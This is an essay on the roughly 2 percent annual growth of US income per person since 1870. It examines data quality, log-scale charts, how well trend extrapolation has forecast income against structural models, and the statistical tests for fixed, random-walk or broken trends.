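# The Two Percent Trend: Steady Long-Run Growth in Income per Person as a Basis for Forecasting

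## The two percent trend and the data behind it

The two percent trend is the long-run growth of income per person in the United States, which has averaged about 2 percent a year since 1870. The average over most long periods since then has stayed near that figure, through the Great Depression, two world wars, and the adoption of electricity, the car, antibiotics, the computer and the internet. Forecasters can simply assume that the past average will continue, which is called trend extrapolation. The alternative is a structural forecast, which starts from a stated cause of growth such as investment, education, demography or a new technology.

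Some forecasters expect AI to bring explosive growth, meaning growth of world output above 30 percent a year, which would double output in under three years. The long, steady trend is the obvious evidence to cite against them. The economics blog Conversable Economist does so in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), noting that US growth continued at 2 percent while computing power became vastly cheaper over half a century. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose chart the post reproduces, accepts the 150 years of stability in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed growth up, though he expects bottlenecks to slow the acceleration.

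### The measure and the scale

Income per person here means GDP per capita, the inflation-adjusted value of a country's yearly output divided by its population. It is an average, so it does not show how income is distributed. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for United States* notes that it also makes no deduction for machines wearing out or for the depletion of natural resources. Two related measures often appear in the same debates. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it can diverge from income per person when people work more or fewer hours. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain.

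The United States gets the attention because for most of the last century it has represented the frontier, meaning the richest economies of a period. A poorer country can grow very fast for decades by adopting machines and methods already in use elsewhere. An economy at the frontier has no richer economy to copy, so its growth depends far more on new ideas.

Growth compounds, which means that each year's increase comes on top of all the earlier ones. If income starts at y and grows at a rate g, then after t years it is

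y × (1 + g)^t

At 2 percent a year, income per person doubles in 35 years and rises about sevenfold in a century, compared with 2.7-fold at 1 percent and 19-fold at 3 percent.

A compounding series curves upward ever more steeply on an ordinary chart. Economists therefore usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so the step from $2,000 to $4,000 is as tall as the step from $32,000 to $64,000. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log y + t × log(1 + g), which is a straight line in t. As Conversable Economist explains in an earlier post, constant 2 percent growth is then a straight line, and actual US income is sometimes slightly above it and sometimes slightly below.

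### From 1870 to 2025

Jones (2016) gives the standard modern statement of the trend in *The Facts of Economic Growth*. In 2009 dollars, he puts income per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold increase. He split the record into periods, mostly with business-cycle peaks as endpoints so that a recession at one end would not distort the average. The table gives his growth rates, and its last row extends them to 2025.

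| Period | Growth of US GDP per capita (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| 1870–2007 | 2.03 |
| 1870–1929 | 1.76 |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23 |
| 1900–1950 | 2.06 |
| 1950–2007 | 2.16 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 |
| 1973–2007 | 1.93 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 |
| 1995–2007 | 2.13 |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72 |
| 2007–2025 (from official data) | 1.26 |

Income per person grew at almost the same rate in both halves of the twentieth century, but it grew faster after 1929 than before. A century of growth at the earlier rate would multiply income by 5.8, and a century at the later rate would multiply it by 9.3. Jones warns against concluding that growth has steadily accelerated, because after 1950 it was fast until 1973, slower until 1995, and then fast again for a few years.

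For the last row, dividing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* series by its *Population* series gives $9,773 per person in 1929 and $55,561 in 2007, both in 2017 dollars. These figures reproduce Jones's 2.23 percent exactly if the growth rate is calculated as he evidently did, by dividing the logarithm of their ratio by the number of years. The ordinary compound rate is nearly the same, at 2.25 percent. Extending the series with the April 2026 edition of the Bureau's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* gives an income per person of about $69,750 in 2025.

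Growth since 2007 has been slower than in any period Jones listed. Adding those eighteen years to his series lowers the average for 1870–2025 to 1.94 percent, which still rounds to 2. Growth averaged 1.0 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 and 1.8 percent between 2019 and 2025. The Bureau's October 2026 estimate in *Real gross domestic product per capita* put income per person in the third quarter of that year 1.8 percent above its level a year earlier.

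### How the series is built

Jones's chart uses official accounts for the years from 1929. For earlier years it uses estimates by Angus Maddison, an economic historian who reconstructed output and population for much of the world. Jones splices the two series by scaling Maddison's so that it matches the official figure in 1929. The $3,000 for 1870 therefore comes from starting at the official 1929 figure and working backwards at Maddison's growth rates.

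No one measured national output in 1870, so historians estimate it from censuses and surviving production and price records. These estimates could easily be off by a good margin. If true income in 1870 was a fifth lower than the estimate, growth from 1870 to 1929 was 2.14 percent a year instead of 1.76, and most of the gap between growth before and after 1929 disappears. If true income was a fifth higher, the early rate falls to 1.45 percent and the gap widens. The same errors change the 1870–2007 average much less, to 2.19 or 1.90 percent. The claim that growth has averaged about 2 percent since 1870 is therefore fairly safe even with poor early data, but the claim that growth was slower before 1929 depends heavily on the accuracy of Maddison's 1870 figure.

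Estimates of yearly changes in income before 1929 are less reliable. An estimate that interpolates between census years will be too smooth, and one that relies on crops and metals, which tend to have better records, may be too volatile. Any comparison of the size of booms and slumps before and after 1929 has to allow for both possible errors.

Sources disagree even for the years covered by official statistics. Jones writes that income per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years during the Great Depression, but the Bureau's current data show a fall of 29 percent, from $9,773 in 1929 to $6,981 in 1933. A change of base year does not explain the difference, because *Selected Per Capita Income and Product Items*, an older table in 1996 dollars, and the current series both show income down 27 percent by 1932. The 29 percent figure is the better one to use.

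Price indices are a deeper problem. GDP per person in 1929 was $858 in the money of the day, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product per capita*. Converting that to $9,773 in 2017 dollars depends entirely on statisticians' estimate of how far prices rose between 1929 and 2017. Real growth is roughly growth in spending minus growth in prices, so an index that overstates inflation by half a point a year understates growth by the same amount. Over a century, that error would make the true multiple by which income grew about 65 percent larger than the measured one.

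In November 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of third-quarter growth in total output from 3.4 to 4.3 percent at an annual rate. The Rio Times reported in *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its software prices. Such revisions are routine, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis had earlier raised its second-quarter figure from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. They matter less for the long trend than they seem to, because an annual rate states a quarter's growth as if it lasted all year. A 0.9-point change in one quarter's annual rate changes the level of output by only about 0.2 percent.

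New and much-improved goods are harder to handle than ordinary price changes. An index weights each product by how much people spend on it, and it cannot include a product without a price. The blog Nintil, in a 2018 post on why US growth looks so constant, quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark on how this affects estimates for England before 1800. England made real advances in books, glass, spices and gunpowder, but the average household bought little of them, so the advances barely affect measured productivity. Clocks, theatre and eyeglasses also improved, but no usable prices exist for them. The same weighting affects later inventions, because people spend almost nothing on a new product when it first appears, and a large gain to its few users therefore adds very little to GDP.

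A constant error would not undermine the trend. If official figures missed one percentage point of growth every year, the true trend line would be steeper but just as straight. The error could hide real swings in growth only if it were larger in some decades than in others, which is plausible because inventions come in clusters. But to make growth look falsely steady, the missed growth would also have to be large when measured growth was not, decade after decade, and nothing in the index methods guarantees such an offset.

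### What a log plot hides

Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, once asked why the log of US GDP is so "weirdly smooth". Part of Nintil's answer is that exponentials look smoother than they are. The post takes a plain exponential curve and adds random noise, two S-shaped curves and two bell-shaped bumps. It also raises the growth rate by a tenth from 1950 onward (as from 2.0 to 2.2 percent). An exponential still fits the altered curve because the underlying growth is so much larger than these changes, and the fit alone would not reveal them.

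US population is a real example of this. Nintil observes that its growth rate has halved while its log plot remains close to a straight line. In the official figures, the growth rate fell even more, from about 1.75 percent a year in the 1950s to 0.6 percent between 2015 and 2025.

Large losses of income can look small on Jones's chart because its vertical axis is logarithmic and runs from $2,000 to $64,000, which is five doublings. If income per person had kept growing after 2007 at its 1929–2007 rate, it would have reached about $83,000 in 2025 (in 2017 dollars). Actual income per person was about $13,000 lower, a shortfall of 16 percent. On an axis like Jones's, this gap takes up one twentieth of the height. The fall in income from 1929 to 1933, the worst in the official record, takes up about a tenth.

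The objection is right about what the eye can judge, but it does not apply to the average growth rates in the table, which are calculated from income at the start and end of each period and the number of years between. Because these averages use only the endpoints, they would be the same whether income had risen evenly or in large jumps. Measuring how closely income followed the trend line requires calculating its distances from the line.

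### Whether the accounting makes the line straight

Nintil considers whether growth looks steady only because agencies calculate GDP badly. It answers that figures from the World Bank, the OECD, the Penn World Tables, Maddison and national agencies broadly agree, and that the MIT Billion Prices Project's own measure of inflation agreed with the official one. The agreement among the GDP figures is not independent confirmation, because international bodies take most of their figures from national statistical offices. The inflation check is better evidence, but it covers only recent years and can't confirm the nineteenth-century figures.

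Exponential growth is not a tautology of how GDP is defined, because nothing in the definition requires growth of any kind, and measured GDP has risen, stagnated and fallen. The same accounting also yields quite unsteady growth in some countries. *The New Kaldor Facts* (Jones and Romer, 2010) lists, as a basic fact of growth, that growth rates vary more the further a country is from the technology frontier. If the method itself produced steady growth, it would do so for poor countries too. In the figures Jones takes from Maddison, income per person in the West is nearly flat for most of two thousand years.

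Accounting conventions affect the measured growth rate somewhat. Jones points out that the accounts give the government sector zero productivity growth more or less by assumption. This lowers the economy-wide rate in every period and is one reason output per hour in private business grew faster, at 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013. Such an assumption can dampen swings a little, but it cannot explain why the remaining growth, which statisticians do estimate, averaged almost the same before and after 1950.

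### Average, distance and return

People who cite the two percent trend often conflate three claims: that the average growth rate has been stable, that income per person has stayed close to the trend line, and that it returns to the line after a shock. Each could be true without the other two, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The claim that average growth is stable has the best support. Every period of fifty years or more in Jones's table averages between 1.76 and 2.23 percent, and the 52 years from 1973 to 2025, including the weak ones, average 1.70 percent. This stability is remarkable compared with the variety of growth rates in other countries. However, the average depends on the endpoints. The fifty years from 1933, the bottom of the Depression, average 3.1 percent, while the 63 years from 1870 to 1933 average only about 1.1 percent. Even without such extreme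 endpoints, the averages differ enough to matter, because a century of growth at 1.7 percent multiplies income by 5.5, and a century at 2.2 percent multiplies it by 9.

Whether deviations from trend have been small depends on the years examined. Relative to a line through the official figures for 1929 and 2007, income was 35 percent below trend in 1933 and 34 percent above it in 1944, at the height of war production. Between 1947 and 2007, income stayed between 2 percent below the line and 11 percent above it, partly because a line drawn through the 2007 figure must fit well near 2007. By 2025 income was 16 percent below this line but about 7 percent above one that starts from 1929 and rises at exactly 2 percent a year. Describing income as "on trend" or "off trend" therefore means little without specifying the trend.

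The claim that income per person returns to its trend line is the strongest of the three and matters most to forecasters. Statisticians call a series trend-stationary if it returns to a fixed trend line after a shock. If a series has a unit root, shocks shift its level permanently, and growth resumes from the new level. The two kinds of series can have the same average growth rate, but after a deep recession a trend-stationary series should grow unusually fast until it has made up the loss, while one with a unit root need not.

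U.S. income per person returned close to its trend line after the Depression but did not after 2007. It passed its 1929 level in 1939, rose above the trend line during World War II, then fell by 17 percent between 1944 and 1947, ending up only 4 percent above the line. After 2007, income fell in the recession, then grew more slowly than before, and was still below the line eighteen years later.

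## How well a straight line would have forecast income

Someone who draws a trend line through US incomes in 1929 and 2007 already knows where income ended up. A forecaster does not.

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who had figures for US GDP per capita back to 1880 and wanted to predict income in 1987. (He credits the idea to David Weil, who in turn credited Lawrence Summers.) The economist takes the logarithm of income in each year from 1880 to 1929 and finds the straight line

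log y(t) = a + b × t

that makes the sum of the squared distances between the line and the data as small as possible. Here t is the year, a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope, which is the growth rate. Setting t to 1987 and undoing the logarithm gives the forecast.

The forecast for 1987 is only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year between 1880 and 1929 and 1.75 percent between 1929 and 1987. Compounded over 58 years, that difference of 0.06 percentage points makes the forecast about 3.5 percent too high. The rest of the error arises because a line fitted to fifty years of data may miss actual income in 1929, and its slope may differ from the average growth rate between the endpoints.

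Small errors in the growth rate compound into much larger errors in the level of income over 58 years. An error of 0.1 percentage points a year changes the final level by 6 percent, an error of 0.5 points by about a third, and an error of one point by almost 80 percent. To come within 5 percent, the economist had to predict the growth rate of the next two generations to within a tenth of a point.

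An economist in 1929 would have had little reason to expect such accuracy. Jones also compares average growth in 1880–1929 with that in 1950–1987 and finds a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points. But growth varies so much from year to year that the 95 percent confidence interval for this difference runs from −1.69 to +1.88 points. Over the 37 years from 1950 to 1987, a difference at the bottom of that range would have roughly halved final income, and one at the top would have roughly doubled it.

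The forecast is much less accurate with newer data. Jones's 1995 paper used figures from Maddison's publications of 1982 and 1989. His 2016 paper gives growth of 1.76 percent a year for 1870–1929 and implies about 2.25 percent for 1929–1995. If the economist had started from the official 1929 income of $9,773 and assumed growth of 1.76 percent a year, the forecast would have been 28 percent too low by 1995. By 2007 it would have been 31 percent too low, at about $38,600 against an actual $55,561.

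Part of this error may come from the uncertain income figure for 1870. If true income that year was one fifth lower, the implied growth rate is 2.14 percent a year, and the forecast for 2007 is only 7 percent too low. The 5 percent figure is therefore a result for one data set and does not measure how accurate the method is.

### Other starting dates

The same data allow a forecast from any year for which Jones gives a growth rate. Each forecast in the table starts from actual income in the year shown and assumes that average growth since 1870 will continue until 2025.

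| Forecast from | Average growth since 1870 (percent a year) | Actual growth to 2025 (percent a year) | Error in forecast income for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.72 | 1.99 | 28 percent too low |
| 1929 | 1.76 | 2.05 | 24 percent too low |
| 1950 | 1.93 | 1.94 | 1 percent too low |
| 1973 | 2.06 | 1.70 | 21 percent too high |
| 2007 | 2.03 | 1.26 | 15 percent too high |

The forecast from 1950 is almost perfect, but the others miss by 15 to 28 percent. These errors are respectable for forecasts of up to 125 years, during which income rose about twelvefold, but they are large enough to matter to anyone planning pensions or public debt. The forecast from 2007 gets the growth rate most wrong, and it misses income by less than three of the others only because its error has compounded for eighteen years.

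Starting a forecast in a slump produces a much larger error. Extending the average growth of 1870–1933 from the depressed income of 1933 gives a forecast for 2025 that is 72 percent too low. Fitting a line through every year, as Jones did, reduces this risk because no single year has much influence on the slope.

A line fitted to a short record can forecast poorly. In *The 2% per capita growth rule*, an unsigned public notebook, the author fits lines to official US data that start in 1947 and stop in 1970, 1980, 1990, 2000 or 2007, then extends each line to about 2020. The line fitted to data through 1980 ends up a quarter too high. Income had fallen below this projection well before the financial crisis. Between 1990 and 2007 it was always at least 5 percent below, and usually about 8 percent. The author concludes that a forecast from any of these dates ends up materially wrong, and suspects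 that economists invented the 2 percent rule around 1990.

The criticism is fair for lines that use only post-war data. A forecaster in 1973 who took the average since 1950 as the normal rate would have put income in 2025 about 52 percent too high. Using the average since 1870 would have cut that error to 21 percent. But the notebook's conclusion is too broad for lines that use the longer record, since the one drawn in 1950 forecasts income very well.

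More elaborate models can make the same mistakes. Millner and McDermott (2016), in *Model confirmation in climate economics*, tested the growth model inside DICE, a widely used model of the costs and benefits of climate policy. They estimated its productivity trend from US data for 1870–1920 and used actual figures for later labour supply. The model still greatly underestimated output in the second half of the twentieth century, because the post-war boom in productivity could not be predicted from the early data. They repeated the test from many other dates. With thirty years of data and a thirty-year forecast, actual output fell outside the model's 95 percent range more often than not. Fifty-year forecasts did well after the Second World War but poorly before it.

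An early starting date does not always lead to a large underestimate. *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* describes a similar test in which a simple growth model, using data for 1820–1899, gave a median projection only slightly below actual growth after 2000. The model's range of possible outcomes for the years after 1950 was much wider than necessary.

### The benefit of hindsight

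No economist could have done Jones's exercise in 1929, because Maddison published the early figures half a century later. Jones acknowledges this by giving his imagined economist "miraculous access" to the data.

The choice of country also depends on hindsight. Economists study the United States because it became rich and stayed rich, which partly means that its growth held up. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, point to Argentina. Its income per person in 1890 about equalled that of Austria, France or Germany and was much higher than that of Italy, Norway, Sweden or Spain, so someone looking for a promising country then could reasonably have chosen it.

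Jones's figures for fourteen other rich countries show how unusual the United States was. He compares each country's average growth in 1900–1929 with its average in 1950–1987 (for the United States the earlier period starts in 1880). The last column below converts the change into a forecast error, assuming that a forecaster in 1950 knew that year's income and expected growth to return to its earlier average.

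| Country | Rise in average growth (points a year) | Shortfall in forecast income for 1987 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.10 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 1.64 | 45 |
| Australia | 1.83 | 49 |
| Germany | 2.24 | 56 |
| Japan | 3.99 | 77 |

The United States had the smallest change of the fifteen countries, followed by Canada (0.62 points) and Denmark (0.77). Some of the larger changes could be due to chance, since the British and German ones are significant only at the 10 percent level, but those for Japan and Australia are significant at the 1 percent level.

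Jones's explanation is that the war destroyed so much capital that each new factory or machine afterwards added an unusual amount to output. Growth should then have been fast at first and slowed as these countries recovered, as it did in Japan and Germany, where growth fell by roughly 0.15 to 0.18 points a year between 1950 and 1988. The explanation does not fit Australia, which suffered no comparable destruction.

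Forecasts for these countries could therefore be too low or too high. In Japan, a forecast based on pre-war growth would have been far too low for the post-war boom, and one based on growth during the boom would have been far too high for the years that followed.

### Return to the world average

Pritchett and Summers give a more striking example than Jones's. Danish income per person grew at 1.90 percent a year between 1890 and 1916. Extending that rate from 1916 to 2010 gives a forecast of $23,212 in 1990 international dollars, just over 1 percent below the actual income of $23,513.

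They nevertheless think that such successes have given economists a misleading picture of growth. To see how well a country's past growth predicts its future growth, they use data for up to 142 countries and estimate

growth in the next period = a + b × growth in the last period

If b is 1, a country that grew two percentage points faster than another will, on average, continue to grow two points faster, so extrapolation is the right method. If b is 0, past growth doesn't help predict future growth, and the best forecast for every country is the same average.

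From one decade to the next, b is between about 0.2 and 0.4, and growth in the earlier decade explains only 6 to 13 percent of the differences in growth between countries in the later one. Growth in the 1970s has essentially no relationship with growth in the 2000s. Twenty-year averages are not much better predictors, with b at 0.49 between 1960–1980 and 1980–2000 but only 0.22 between 1970–1990 and 1990–2010.

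Suppose the world average is 2 percent and b is 0.3. The forecast for a country that has been growing at 6 percent is then 2 + 0.3 × 4, or 3.2 percent. The forecast is 1.4 percent for a country with no growth and 2 percent for a country already growing at 2 percent.

The United States and Denmark were both growing at close to the world average, so extending their own trends gives nearly the same forecast as assuming a return to the average. The accuracy of that forecast is therefore not evidence that countries have lasting growth rates of their own. When the two methods give different forecasts, as for a country growing at 6 percent, assuming a return to the average is usually much more accurate.

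Fast growth lasts longer than slow growth. For the period since 1980, Pritchett and Summers find an average b of 0.44 for countries above the mean and 0.07 for those below it. But even 0.44 implies that a country loses more than half of its lead in growth rate within a decade. They attribute several well-known forecasting errors to ignoring this, including Paul Samuelson's prediction in his 1961 textbook that the Soviet Union had a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, and the belief in the late 1980s that Japan would keep outgrowing everyone else.

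### Trend against structural forecasts

Some structural forecasts did far worse than a trend line. In the early 1970s Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, used a computer model to predict that the world's material standard of living would peak in 1990 and then decline, but world income per person kept rising after 1990. In a 1973 review quoted in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020), the economist William Nordhaus complained that Forrester was making predictions for the next 130 years without reference to economic theory or data. One bad forecast is weak evidence against structural forecasting in general, and larger comparisons are much less one-sided.

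Bloom, Canning and colleagues (2007), in *Does Age Structure Forecast Economic Growth?*, estimated growth models on data for 67 countries from 1960 to 1980 and used them to forecast average growth from 1980 to 2000. They compared the models' forecasts with those from two simple rules. Assuming that each country would repeat its own past growth gave an average error of 1.77 percentage points a year, and assuming that every country would grow at the earlier cross-country average gave 1.73. The best of their basic structural models had an error of 1.38 points. It used each country's initial income, schooling, price of investment goods and share of land in the tropics, and whether the country was in East Asia.

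This is a real advantage, but the test favoured the structural models. Bloom and colleagues chose the variables from a 2004 study of growth between 1960 and 1996, so their choice drew on knowledge of most of the forecast period, which a forecaster in 1980 could not have had.

Bloom and colleagues also review earlier work by the World Bank economist Aart Kraay. Models that forecast each country's income from its own past did better for 1990–1997, while cross-country growth models did better for 1980–1997. Bloom and colleagues suggest that growth models may be superior at longer horizons, though two overlapping periods that end in the same year are weak evidence for this. In *Growth forecasts using time series and growth models*, Kraay and Monokroussos (1999) stress that the differences between the methods were small compared with the errors of both. The World Bank's own forecasts were about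 as accurate, and they saw some potential in combining the two methods.

Forecasts published before the event are a fairer test, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has made them for decades. Its country economists rely heavily on judgement about investment, policy and other causes of growth, so their forecasts resemble structural forecasts even when they use no formal model. Hellwig (2018), in *Overfitting in Judgment-based Economic Forecasts*, compared IMF forecasts made since 1990 with a deliberately crude rule, which predicts that total output in every country will grow at the average rate of all countries since 1970. The IMF was much more accurate over short horizons. At five years the crude rule was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The IMF did best in advanced economies, but even there it had no significant advantage at five years.

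Celasun, Lee and colleagues (2021) found in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* that the IMF's forecasts for two to five years ahead were systematically too high and often less accurate than historical averages. An IMF article (2015) concluded that forecasts by IMF and World Bank teams for 70 developing economies allowed for too little return to the average.

According to Consensus Economics' *The Growth Forecast Puzzle*, forecasts of world growth made ten years ahead were too high in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. The US trend line was also too high in those years, so the forecasters' optimism alone does not prove that the trend was better.

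Bloom and colleagues made one real forecast that was more accurate than assuming 2 percent growth. Using data for 2000, they predicted that US income per person would grow at 1.6 percent a year until 2020, well below its 2.3 percent growth over the previous two decades. Actual growth was about 1.2 percent a year between 2001 and 2019. The same model predicted 4.3 percent for Japan, but Japan grew slowly throughout the forecast period.

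Extrapolation has not clearly beaten structural forecasting. Over five years, a plain average does about as well as the IMF's experts. Over twenty years, a small structural model did somewhat better than extrapolation, in a test that favoured the model. The simple rule that performs well is usually an average across many countries. Using a country's own past growth was the least accurate of the five basic methods that Bloom and colleagues compared. The distinction hardly matters for the United States, because its own trend has been so close to the average.

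### Why a simple rule can win

It may seem odd that a rule with no information about investment, education or policy can match people who study all of them. Hellwig explains it by splitting the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of growth that no method can predict. Bias is the error from leaving out real causes of growth. Variance is the error from estimating the effects of those causes with too little data, so that the estimates partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Assuming average growth leaves out every cause and so has a large bias, but its variance is small because it requires estimating only one number. Adding causes to the model tends to reduce the bias and increase the variance.

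Hellwig demonstrates this with artificial data in which 49 variables determine the outcome. With a large sample, the model that includes all 49 gives the best forecasts. With a small sample, it does worse than a model that uses none of them, even though it is the true model, because there is too little data to estimate how much each variable matters.

There is little data on long-run growth. Forty years of history for 190 countries contain only 1,520 separate five-year growth rates, and many of those move together because countries share the same booms and recessions. A single country provides far less data, and the US record from 1870 contains only five separate thirty-year periods. The results of Bloom and colleagues are consistent with this, since their models with nine and sixteen variables explained growth before 1980 better than their five-variable model but were less accurate in forecasting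 growth after 1980.

People also pay too much attention to recent events. Hellwig finds that IMF forecasters gave the previous year's growth much more weight than its predictive value justified, especially at long horizons, and that they overreacted to investment. A long average limits this error. If growth runs one point above normal for a decade, a hundred-year average rises by only 0.1 points. A shorter record gives less protection, which is why the line fitted only to post-war data did so badly.

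A long average reacts just as slowly to a permanent change in growth as to a temporary one, but structural models may not do any better. In the 67 countries that Bloom and colleagues studied, average growth fell from 2.7 percent a year in 1960–1980 to 1.3 percent in 1980–2000. Their best basic model overestimated growth by an average of 1.1 percentage points a year, the simple rules by about 1.4, and the models with nine and sixteen variables by about 1.6.

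## Statistical tests of what kind of trend it is

The trend line drawn in 1929 missed income per person in 1987 by 5 percent on one set of historical figures. On newer figures, a similar forecast missed income per person in 2007 by 31 percent. The small miss could reflect skill or luck, depending on how income behaves after a shock and whether growth compounds. At least four kinds of process could have produced a record like the American one.

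### Four processes

If income is trend-stationary, it fluctuates around a fixed line:

log y(t) = a + b × t + u(t)

u(t) = ρ × u(t−1) + e(t)

Here u is the gap between income and the line, e is the current year's shock, and ρ (between 0 and 1) is the share of last year's gap that remains. If ρ is 0.9, half of any gap closes in about seven years and 88 percent closes in twenty years.

If ρ equals 1, gaps never close. Income then follows a random walk with drift, the simplest process with a unit root:

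log y(t) = log y(t−1) + b + e(t)

A trend with breaks lies between these two. Most shocks fade, but at a few dates the trend's level or slope changes permanently.

Additive growth drops the logarithm. Its proponents apply it to total factor productivity (TFP), written here as A:

A(t) = A(t−1) + b + e(t)

TFP then rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls as its level rises.

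The choice between a fixed line and a random walk matters most when income is far from the line. In 2025, US income per person was 16 percent below the line through its 1929 and 2007 values. To return to that line by 2050, it would have to grow about 2.9 percent a year. If the shortfall is permanent and income grows only at the line's rate, growth will be 2.2 percent a year.

The kind of trend a forecaster assumed mattered more in 1933. A forecaster who knew the average growth rate of 1870–1929 and expected a full recovery from the Depression would have predicted an income per person of about $38,600 for 2007. One who treated the losses as permanent would have predicted about $25,700. Actual income was $55,561, so both forecasts were too low, the second by much more.

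### The odds of a 5 percent miss

The processes also imply different margins of error. Suppose income follows a random walk whose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 5 percent. Independent shocks partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of years. After 58 years it is 5 × √58, or about 38 percent, so a forecast would come within 5 percent only by luck.

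Actual shocks were a little smaller than 5 percent, at least outside the Depression and the Second World War. When Jones compares average growth in 1880–1929 with that in 1950–1987, the difference has a standard error of 0.893 percentage points, which implies that annual growth rates had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Using 4.1 percent instead of 5 gives 31 percent after 58 years.

The forecaster also has to estimate b from 49 years of data. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.6 percentage points a year, which adds up to 34 percent over the forecast period. Together, the two sources of error give a standard deviation of 46 percent, so the forecast has only about a 9 percent chance of being within 5 percent of actual income.

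Old shocks fade under a fixed trend, so a small miss is much less surprising than under a random walk, where shocks are permanent. The success of the 1929 forecast is therefore some evidence for a fixed trend, but only on the older data. On the newer figures, the forecast missed 2007 by 37 percent in logarithms. A random walk would routinely produce a miss of that size, because 78 years of permanent shocks would give a standard deviation of 36 percent.

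### Tests for a change in growth

Jones ran four tests on US growth rates from 1880 to 1987. The last column compares each test statistic with the value it had to pass to count as significant.

| Question | Estimate | Test statistic and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Did growth drift up or down over time? | Up by 0.0013 points a year | 0.10, against about 2 |
| Do changes in the growth rate last forever? (augmented Dickey-Fuller test) | A coefficient of 0.246, where 1 would mean forever | −7.98, against −3.51 |
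| Did average growth shift at some unknown date? | Up by 1.63 points in 1933 | 2.14, against 6.17 |
| Did average growth differ between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987? | Up by 0.096 points | 0.11, against about 2 |

Only the Dickey-Fuller test gives a significant result, and it supports steady growth. Its null hypothesis is that growth rates have a unit root, meaning that a rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent would have no tendency to reverse. The test decisively rejects this, and a fast year only slightly affects growth in the next.

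Jones tested the growth rate of income, not its level, so this result can't show whether income returns to its trend line. Growth has a constant average whether income follows a fixed trend or a random walk with drift. Rejecting a unit root also doesn't guarantee that average growth stayed constant. The same test rejects one just as strongly for Japan, with a statistic of −8.10, although Japanese growth was four percentage points higher after the war than before 1930.

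The other three tests found no significant change, but they had little power to detect a moderate one, as Jones acknowledges. His interval for the difference between the two averages runs from −1.69 to +1.88 points, and his interval for the time trend runs from −0.25 to +0.28 points per decade. Over the whole 107 years, the trend interval allows anything from a fall of 2.7 points in the growth rate to a rise of 3 points.

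The difference between the two averages had to exceed about 1.75 percentage points to be statistically significant, which is almost as large as the growth rate itself. A real change of one point would have produced a difference that large only about one time in five. With growth this volatile, detecting a one-point change four times out of five would take two periods of about 260 years each.

The 1933 result is an estimated increase of 1.63 points in annual growth, which would multiply final income by 2.4 if it lasted until 1987. Part of the increase is recovery from the bottom of the Depression, but the test could not distinguish even a change this large from chance.

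A forecaster needs to know the underlying rate that produced the two averages. The test results are consistent with a constant rate, but also with changes that would make a forecast for the next fifty years badly wrong.

### Fixed, wandering or broken

Economists run the Dickey-Fuller test on the level of income to find out whether it returns to its trend line. The test checks whether growth is usually faster when income is below the line and slower when it is above. If gaps take a decade or more to close, a few decades of data contain few complete returns, which makes a slow return hard to distinguish from no return. More frequent observations help little because they don't lengthen the period covered.

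Francis Diebold and Abdelhak Senhadji argued in *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again* (1996) that long annual records of US output, reaching back to the nineteenth century, clearly favour a fixed trend over a random walk. Many economists had concluded by the early 1990s that US output data could not settle the question. The largest gap between output and trend in the long records, however, opened in the Depression and later closed, and the paper was written before the lasting gap that followed 2007.

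A break in the trend can also distort the test's result. Suppose income follows one line until 1929 and a steeper one from 1945. If a single line is fitted to all the data, income stays far below it for decades and then far above it, as if shocks never faded. The test would then tend to indicate a unit root even if every ordinary shock disappeared within a few years.

Ben-David and Papell (1994) dealt with this in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* by allowing each country's trend to break once and letting the data choose the date. This method requires stricter thresholds than testing a date fixed in advance, because searching many years will usually turn up something that looks like a break. They applied it to annual GDP in 16 countries, with up to 130 years of data.

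Allowing for a break made it easier to reject the unit root. Most countries grew fairly steadily for several decades until a sudden, large fall in GDP. In standard growth theory, an economy then grows fast until it regains its old path, then returns to its old rate. Most countries instead grew at roughly double their earlier rate for many decades, even after they had passed the old path. This is evidence that rebuilding destroyed factories and machines doesn't fully explain the post-war boom, since rebuilding should have stopped adding to growth once the losses were replaced.

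Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell, in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, allowed for two breaks in the trend and rejected the unit root for three-quarters of the countries, about 50% more countries than with one break. Growth slowed after the post-war break in about half of the countries. But in most countries, including most of those where it slowed, growth was still faster after the second break than in the decades before the first.

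These rejections depend partly on method. Tests that calculate their thresholds by resampling each country's own data reject the unit root less often, and relaxing the assumption that shocks follow a bell curve reduces the number of rejections further. Every extra break also makes a line fit better. A line whose height could change every year would fit any record perfectly and would be a random walk.

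Broken trends describe the past better than they predict the future. If income returns to a trend line, a forecast can be quite precise until the next break. But the tests can identify a break only after it has happened, and a forecaster in 1928 had no way to know that one was a year away. For a century-long forecast, the chance of another break probably matters more than how quickly income returns to its current trend line.

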